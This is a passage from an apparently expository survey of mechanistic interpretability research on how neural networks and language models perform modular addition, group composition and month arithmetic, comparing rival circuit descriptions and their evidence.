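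They offer two guarantees of faithfulness. With input robustness, the parts outside the circuit are fixed at zero, and the circuit has to match the network on every input within a small distance of a few chosen images. With patching robustness, the circuit runs on the chosen images themselves, and it has to match the network when the other parts are set to any values that a nearby image produces. This covers every resampling ablation within the neighbourhood.

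In the main experiments, each circuit had to work around three images. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits by testing only the three images themselves, then checked whether those circuits were input-robust:

| Task | Parts in the network | Circuit size, tested on images only | Share of these that are robust | Circuit size, with proof | Search time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
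| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that matched the network on the three images failed to match it on some nearby image, and adding a few parts prevented this. Searching without proofs took less than half a second. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation did similarly badly on patching robustness, with 33% to 63% passing.

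The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the input. In the digit network, each input value could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

Hadad and colleagues also prove how small a circuit is. A common search removes parts one at a time until no single part can be removed, but removing two together may still be possible. For example, if the output is v₁ + v₂ + v₃ and v₂ and v₃ always cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though removing only one would change it. The search avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't have this property, as the smaller version of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit showed. Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined requirement of input and patching robustness does, provided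 that the patching neighbourhood includes the input neighbourhood and that any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed.

These proofs are local, whereas the bounds for the largest-of-four models cover all possible inputs. The proofs also don't test an account of what the parts do, so a circuit can pass even if nobody understands it. Current verification software can't handle large models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives local guarantees for attention in transformers. Its method can certify, for instance, that the positions a head attends to most stay the same under every small change to an input.

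## Deciding between rival descriptions of one network

Interventions and proofs test one description at a time. To choose between two descriptions, researchers need a measurement for which the two imply different results, and must check that both describe the same step of the computation. These problems came up in two disputes, one over networks that add and one over networks that combine permutations.

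### Two measures for telling clocks from pizzas

Zhong and colleagues claimed that attention determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with constant attention learn the pizza algorithm, and networks with learned attention, which can multiply waves, tend to learn the clock algorithm. The researchers defined two measures to sort many networks automatically.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly the two inputs, a and b, affect the logit for an answer c. It is the cosine between the logit's gradients with respect to a's embedding and b's embedding, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are equal and the cosine is 1. In the clock algorithm, the gradient for a points at the angle ω(c − b) and the gradient for b at ω(c − a). Their cosine is cos ω(a − b), which averages to 0.

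**Distance irrelevance** uses only the logits of the right answers:

(average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread means the standard deviation. In the pizza algorithm, the right answer's logit depends only on a − b, so the measure is 0. An ideal clock gives every right answer the same logit, so the measure is 0/0, which is undefined. The measure's value for a real clock therefore depends entirely on the network's imperfections.

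| | Ideal pizza | Network with constant attention | Ideal clock | Network with learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. They suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks fell between the two algorithms, perhaps because they used the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others.

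The comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which was true of 34% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly. It also classifies networks mainly by their outputs, because Zhong and colleagues treat the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| in the logits as the defining feature of the pizza algorithm, whatever circuit produces it. This is risky because the modulo-59 network that Yip and colleagues analysed has constant attention, yet its secondary frequencies make its logits fit the clock formula better.

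### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks, and others without attention, as versions of one algorithm. It names the algorithm after the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits addition with a composite modulus into separate additions with smaller moduli. For example, 4 + 5 modulo 6 splits into additions modulo 2 and modulo 3. Modulo 2, the inputs are 0 and 1, so the answer is odd. Modulo 3, they are 1 and 2, so the answer is divisible by 3. The only odd multiple of 3 from 0 to 5 is 3, so the answer is 3.

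Waves can also pick out cosets, which here are sets of numbers with the same remainder. Modulo 6, a wave of frequency 3 separates odd from even numbers, and a wave of frequency 2 depends only on the remainder after division by 3.

A prime modulus such as 7 has no useful cosets, but each wave is still high on some numbers and low on others. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers near a wave's peak an approximate coset. The answer to 4 + 6 modulo 7 is again 3. The wave of frequency 2 that peaks at 3 is also high at 0 and 6. The wave of frequency 3 that peaks at 3 is also high at 1 and 5, so 3 is the only number in both approximate cosets.

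| Answer c | Modulo 6: k = 3 | k = 2 | Total | Modulo 7: k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |

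The totals are sums of cos ω(a + b − c), the same formula that Nanda and colleagues found in the logits of the modulo-113 network. The new account therefore doesn't dispute that formula. It adds an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random and have equal weight, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

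m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. Squaring the modulus raises this only to eight. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both constant and learned attention.

The account also describes the neurons more simply. In the first layer, the pre-activation of a "simple neuron" is

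cos(ωa + φ_a) + cos(ωb + φ_b)

This formula closely fitted first-layer neurons over a wide range of training settings, and networks usually kept their accuracy when the formulas replaced the neurons. In transformers with several layers, describing later neurons also requires waves in a + b.

In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues contrast the simple-neuron formula with the one that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their neurons, which includes products of waves. The two formulas can both be right about the same neuron, because the simple-neuron formula describes the input to ReLU and Nanda and colleagues fitted the output. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of waves.

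### A disc where the clock predicts a circle

McCracken and colleagues still allowed that clock and pizza circuits might be different ways to carry out their algorithm. But in December 2025, the same group argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks.

The paper looks at all neurons of one frequency together. Every input pair gives them a list of pre-activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A theorem describes the shape of these points for simple neurons, in two cases:

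- **Equal phases.** If φ_a = φ_b in every neuron, the points lie in two dimensions, with coordinates cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb. They fill a disc.
- **Independent phases.** If φ_a and φ_b vary independently, the points need four dimensions, with coordinates cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb. They form a torus, the surface of a ring.

The proof of the equal-phase case is one line of algebra:

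cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = (cos ωa + cos ωb) cos φ − (sin ωa + sin ωb) sin φ

Every neuron mixes the same two quantities in proportions that depend on its phase. These quantities are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm.

The group tested this on the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In both networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variance at the frequency examined. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention, four directions explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

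Two directions are consistent with a clock, which also has just two quantities, cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b), but the shape of the points is not. A clock would place every pair on the edge of a circle, whereas the points in the published "clock" network filled a disc, with pairs from opposite sides of the embedding circle near the centre. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the embedding circle, while a clock's total response would be the same for every pair.

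The evidence against the clock comes from the measurements. The paper also says that the clock "cannot occur" under the theorem's assumptions. This is true but shows little, because the theorem assumes simple neurons, which receive no products of waves.

### Do the old measures still separate the networks?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* also repeated the two older measures on hundreds of networks and compared the results using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is 0 if they are identical. Distances are comparable within a column:

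| Networks compared | Inputs that activate each neuron most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Learned attention and embeddings added without attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Learned attention and embeddings side by side | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The gradient column doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the two kinds of attention give very similar networks under every measure. The distance of 0.78 is not much smaller than the others, and the paper's table lists it as a "very strong difference". The kind of attention clearly affects how the inputs interact, although individual networks overlap too much for either measure to always identify the kind.

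A more serious weakness of the measures is that networks given the embeddings side by side score as a clock should, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, although they have no attention to multiply with. The paper suggests that the measures mainly detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b.

Different phases can indeed produce a clock's logits. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* calculates what a simple neuron with independent random phases contributes on average to the logit of c:

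(4/(3π²)) cos ω(a + b − c) ≈ 0.135 cos ω(a + b − c)

This is exactly the clock formula, so high distance irrelevance is weak evidence for a clock inside the network. Researchers still use the measure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 for its modulo-31 networks and compares them with the earlier clock and pizza values.

### Which claims conflict

Much of the dispute arises because the rival descriptions refer to different steps of the computation. "Clock" can refer to the logits, the output of attention, or the whole procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and the logits of the same networks. The Chinese remainder account is more general. It describes only how several frequencies each narrow down the answer, so it can't be used to determine how attention and ReLU produce waves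 at those frequencies.

The descriptions disagree about what reaches the neurons. The neurons receive waves in a + b if attention completes the multiplication, but separate waves in a and b if it mainly averages. The disc is evidence for averaging, even in the network that served as the standard example of a clock.

However, attention contributes some multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that when attention is learned, some first-layer neurons also receive a wave in a + b, and calls attention a "weak non-linearity". This fits the modulo-113 network, where the heads form products at only two of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had attributed the multiplication to attention and neurons together, so the new results conflict less with their account than with the version in which attention does all the multiplication.

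Researchers have not agreed on one set of terms. In 2026, Nguyen cited clock and pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve the same task, and also cited the Chinese remainder account as unifying them.

### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible permutations and has to output the result of applying the right one and then the left one. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The permutations form a mathematical group, as do the numbers under modular addition.

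Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. They proposed three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The neurons multiply these to get ρ(xy).
3. The output weights score each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace is largest when z = xy.

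For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos ω(a + b − c), so the clock is a special case.

In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only this part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the product matrix of the more important representation from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.8 of uniform guessing. But the account doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

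Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and came to a different conclusion. They found that each neuron's inputs take only a few values, one for each coset of a subgroup. A typical neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves object 5 to place 1. To do this, it adds one number from each row:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
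|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left permutation moves k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right permutation moves 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the right permutation moves 5 to 2 and the left one moves 2 to 1, the numbers are −2 and 2, which sum to 0, so the neuron stays at 0. If the right one moves 5 to 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron becomes active, which rules out all answers that move 5 to 1. A sum of −4 would also rule them out, but ReLU turns it into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the permutation.

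### Using accuracy bounds to compare the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both observations were correct for every network they examined, but incomplete because neither explained how the neurons work together.

The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the most common representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and all neurons share a vector a (here a and b are vectors, not numbers to add):

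pre-activation = bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′

output weight for z = −bᵀρ(z)b′

Since ρ(x) only rearranges the five vectors, the first term takes at most five values, one for each column in the coset table. The neurons must cover all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. When they do, their sum depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so an idealised network of this kind treats all 14,400 input pairs alike, and a single run is enough to check them all.

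To compare the descriptions, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs. Each proof builds an idealised network from the description, calculates the right answer's lead, and subtracts the largest possible difference between the idealised and real logits. An input counts as correct only if a positive lead remains. They applied the proofs to 100 networks, each of which really does get every input right:

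| What the proof uses | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| Rearranged vectors | 50.4% |
| Rearranged vectors, only the 55 networks without a known mismatch | 91.7% |

The proofs based on rearranged vectors took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. The coset description fails because many different weights satisfy it. It requires the two contributions to cancel for certain permutations but doesn't specify how large their sum is for the others, so the proof has to use the worst-case value.

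The new description failed on some networks, where the bound was near zero. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found either that the neurons did not share the vector a or that some of the pairs were missing. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

The new description also explains why networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The representation account had left this unexplained, since the two should be about equally hard to learn. The representation learned more often needs at least 25 neurons because its smallest set of vectors has five members, while the other needs at least 100 because its smallest set has ten.

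Interventions had not distinguished between the accounts. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction on a network where that account can't be right. The 0% bound doesn't refute the coset account either, because some of Wu and colleagues' worst-case assumptions may have been too strong, as they acknowledge. But the comparison does show that cosets alone don't specify enough to explain the networks' accuracy.

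In the addition dispute, McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, and they cite the coset results as having refuted the representation account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) instead describes the two accounts as unified.

### How many descriptions fit one network

Sometimes a very large number of descriptions pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts them for a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It can be built from simpler logic gates as "x or y, but not both", or as "x and not y, or y and not x".

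They searched for circuits and found 85 subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543. They also searched in the other direction, starting from only two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

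The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts are high partly because the tests are easy to pass. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from noise, and a gate label specifies only whether a neuron's activation is high or low. Requiring a formula to predict the size of each activation as well would rule out many labellings. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

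Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to narrow the choice:

- **Preferring the smallest circuit.** This did not single out one description in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account.
- **Accounting for everything.** A description could have to cover all the network's states and give causal evidence for leaving out any part.
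- **Combining criteria.** An account that passes several different kinds of test is more credible than one that scores perfectly on a single measure.

Training a network on more tasks also reduced the number of valid descriptions, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity.

Another possible remedy, drawn from the addition networks, is to look directly at the quantity on which the accounts differ. Swaroop proved that three idealised adders, with different combinations of square and cosine waves in their weights, all reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. They can be distinguished by plotting their weights, but not by measuring their accuracy. Similarly, the shape of the pre-activations was better evidence for deciding between clock and pizza than any measure of the logits.

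Méloux and colleagues also question whether a description has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, several descriptions may be equally good. The clock formula is enough to predict the logits of many addition networks, but someone who wants to edit the values that attention passes to the neurons needs to know whether those values form a disc or a circle.

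## Describing addition inside a large language model

In a language model trained on ordinary text, the heads and neurons that add also serve other computations. Researchers can't test the model on every text that might contain a sum, so they choose a set of prompts, and their description is established only for those prompts until someone tests it on others. The problem is easier in one respect than for networks that add digit by digit. Models such as GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 represent a number such as 95 as a single token, so they don't have to carry from one answer token to the next.

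### Neurons that apply narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four language models that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example was Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They kept only prompts that the model answers correctly and used activation patching on 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model build up the answer.

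This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 out of 1. The score depends on the ratio between the right answer's logit and the highest logit, so it is more lenient than accuracy. If the right answer had a logit of 19 and a wrong one had 20, the ratio would still be 0.95, even though the model would give the wrong answer.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high. Many of them respond to a pattern that a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of those numbers. For 226 − 68, it raises the logits of both the right answer, 158, and wrong answers such as 157. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and the model outputs the answer whose logit they raise most in total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

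They matched neurons to rules automatically by comparing the prompts that most activate each neuron with the prompts each rule covers. An overlap of more than 0.6 counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. Removing all the neurons that matched a given rule lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and usually lowered it more on prompts the rule covers than on others. The rules therefore partly describe what the neurons do, but a neuron can match a rule and still not follow it on many prompts.

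These departures matter because a list of rules without activation strengths can't predict which sums the model gets wrong. When the researchers compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons together added slightly less to the right answer's logit.

About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, and the rest also mattered for at least one other.

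### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activation at the token for a number a was close to

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. A wave with period T repeats every T numbers, so each T gives a circle, and the first entry gives a straight line. A line and one circle together form a helix, and the researchers use the same word for a line with several circles.

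To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with a fitted point for the right one. The table shows how far this raised the right answer's logit at the best layer:

| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
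| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also has nine functions, one of which, the sine with period 2, is zero at every whole number. It therefore does better than the general-purpose alternatives without having more freedom. But it did worse than the nine directions on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't the model's complete representation of numbers.

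For GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in four steps:

1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last position.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn this helix into logits.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls this the clock algorithm, after the method found in the modulo-113 network, but could not isolate the multiplication in the third step. The pizza networks show that neurons can also produce waves in a + b without receiving products of waves. Finding a helix before and after a layer is therefore not enough to determine how the layer adds.

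The formulas for single neurons are also approximate. Replacing the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves gave about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs. In Llama, the helix for a + b had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama has gated neurons, each of which multiplies two weighted sums.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

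A 2025 trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, followed the sum 36 + 59 through the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Two paths run side by side:

- One combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5".
- The other combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get "the sum is about 92".

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The first path goes through a feature for the specific combination of 6 and 9, much like an entry in an addition table. This extra step is useful because a single ordinary feature can't detect an exact sum, such as 5. An ordinary feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers and is active if the total is positive. Suppose one were active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so at least one of these totals must also be positive, although neither sum is 5. A gated neuron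 can avoid this limit because it multiplies.

Interventions partly supported the two paths. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The feature for 6 and 9 also shows why a description based on sums alone is incomplete. It is active in tables of observation times and in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the publication year, 1995. The trace doesn't explain how the model finds the two numbers to add in such texts, because it takes attention patterns as given. The model's own explanation doesn't help either, because when asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, a step that does not appear in the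 trace.

### Rules and waves

The three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule and a set of waves can describe the same activations. For example, if a neuron is active only when the sum ends in 5, its activation pattern repeats every ten numbers and is exactly a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Three of these periods belong to the helix. Keeping only those three waves and the constant preserves the peak, with a value of 0.6 for sums that end in 5 and at most 0.22 for all others. Similarly, the line and the wave with period 100 encode the sum's approximate size.

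The fit isn't perfect, because the trace also includes features for sums that begin with 9. These features have to switch on sharply at 90, which a few waves can't reproduce.

The larger disagreement is about whether the neurons form an unordered collection of rules, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, or an algorithm, as Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Naming each neuron's pattern doesn't decide between these descriptions. A better test is whether neurons with the same period produce outputs that add up to the right point on a circle, which there would be no reason to expect from unrelated rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found such an arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B.

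### From August to 14 to February

The paper's main question was how the model answers "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that the model stores the months on a circle, so it could have rotated by six months instead, as in addition modulo 12.

It does the addition separately on circles with periods that suit decimal numbers. The angles for this example are:

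| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Sum (14) | For comparison: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 72° |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 28.8° |

In every row, the first two angles add up to the third, after subtracting a full turn where necessary. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so the longer periods are needed to distinguish 14 from 4, which would be April.

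Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents each quantity at the last position. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping only the month gave the expected answer in 93.4% of cases, and swapping only the number of months did so in 97.5%. Just after it, they could no longer swap the month cleanly, but swapping the result worked in 85.2% of cases. The model therefore combines the two inputs in this layer. A circle for the answer month doesn't reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, which is evidence against the model computing the answer by rotating along the circle of months.

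The best evidence for the intermediate 14 comes from copying activations between tasks. The researchers searched for the relevant directions separately for sums and for months, then patched along both sets:

- **From sums to months.** Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, such patches worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions about months correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.
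- **From months to sums.** Copying from "six months after August" into any sum should produce 14. Such patches gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They never produced a month.

The patches from months to sums also distinguish 9 from 21, although both stand for September. An adder working modulo 12 would not distinguish them. Even on questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model can therefore add correctly and then fail to convert the sum to a month.

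Sums of months never reach 100, so the model may not represent the hundreds digit in these questions, which could explain the answers that are 100 too high.

### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that add, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output direction lies in the space that holds the result of plain sums. In layer 18, 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the layer) scored above 0.4. These 28 included all the neurons that passed the same cut-off for months (16) and weekdays (15), and all but one of the 26 that passed it for hours.

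They then set either these neurons or all the others in layer 18 to zero, leaving the remaining layers unchanged:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 later | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 later | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
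| Hours, up to 24 later | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons clearly matter, and they account for most of layer 18's contribution. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also be able to produce many of the answers. One of the neurons has a negative activation on every prompt, so zero ablation changes its average activation as well as removing its variation.

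The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group is active at regular intervals as the sum increases and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's contribution as an arrow on its circle. In each group they plotted, the arrows add up to one that points roughly to the position of 22, an organisation that a collection of unrelated rules would not explain.

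Single neurons still look like narrow rules. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Removing both shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The short periods therefore seem to help distinguish neighbouring answers such as 13, 14 and 15, which are close together on a circle with period 100.

How a neuron combines the two inputs is less clear. Llama's neurons compute

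activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the input to the layer, g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly use g for one input and u for the other. One neuron, for example, has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, while its other factor responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

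Such a neuron could come close to multiplying two waves directly. Without the distortion from SiLU, the product would be

cos ωa cos ωb = ½ cos ω(a + b) + ½ cos ω(a − b)

The clock algorithm requires the first wave, and the other would have to cancel across the group. This would fill the gap in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, but Feucht and colleagues propose only that the split helps the model use multiplication. In plain sums, all 28 neurons use both factors to read both numbers, so this explanation can't be complete.

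### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues also tried to set the sum directly. They trained linear probes to find the circles in plain sums, then used the same directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Moving the point on every relevant circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June.

Averaged over prompts, this usually moved probability to the intended answer. As the directions came only from plain sums, it is good evidence that the tasks share a representation. But the new points were far outside the normal range. If the original point on a circle was at distance r from the centre, the researchers placed the new one at

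10r × (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

where n is the intended sum. Even then, the results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January".

Feucht and colleagues conclude that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the large values. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they copy values the model produced on real prompts, though they can still create unnatural combinations.

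### Larger sums and sharper circles

In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined whether better circles would give better answers. They extended the months task to all 1,074 questions with a sum of at most 96. The model correctly answered all 66 questions with a sum up to 12, but its overall accuracy was only 36.3%, so its accuracy on the others must be about 32%. Feucht and colleagues had measured 65.3% with the same model and wording because their questions went no further than 24 months after the starting month.

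Todd and colleagues then trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters, on questions with sums up to 24. They trained one adapter on the correct answers, as usual. They trained the other without answers, by moving the average activation for each starting month and each number of months towards its ideal position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in layer 18.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on all 1,074 questions |
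|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Adapter trained on answers | 71.9% |
| Adapter trained on circles | 73.3% |
| Original, with the improved circles copied in | 37.3% |

Both kinds of training made the decimal circles sharper. The adapter trained on circles supports the Llama account, because the researchers chose its training target from that account alone and the training roughly doubled accuracy.

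The last row shows a limit of this description. If blurred circles were the main cause of the mistakes, copying the sharp circles into the original model should have fixed most of the mistakes, but it had almost no effect. Copying the 16 most changed directions instead recovered most of the improvement. Training on the circles must therefore have changed something else that the model's addition depends on, which the description doesn't identify.

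### How complete the Llama account is

We can score the account against the seven items that a complete description must state:

| Item | What the account gives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every combination within a stated range for four tasks, mainly in one wording each | Complete for these prompts |
| Behaviour | Which answer the model ranks first, with accuracy by size of sum | Complete |
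| Units | 28 neurons and circles with six periods | Mostly complete; the researchers chose the cut-off by eye and probably missed neurons with long periods |
| Functions | Adding angles on each circle; activation patterns for the neurons | Partial; no derivation from the weights, and no function for turning 14 into February |
| Mapping | Layer 18 adds at the last position | Partial; the conversion happens somewhere in later layers |
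| Error | Accuracy after ablation and success rates for patches | Partial; good for the addition step, but not for the whole path from question to answer |
| Unexplained | The conversion, the numbering of weekdays and the need for strong steering | Stated openly |

The restriction on inputs matters. When the question was about the month a pregnant woman will give birth, the intact model's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 18.8%. Removing the 28 neurons lowered it further, to 13.2%, so they contribute there too. The account doesn't explain why the wording affects accuracy so much.

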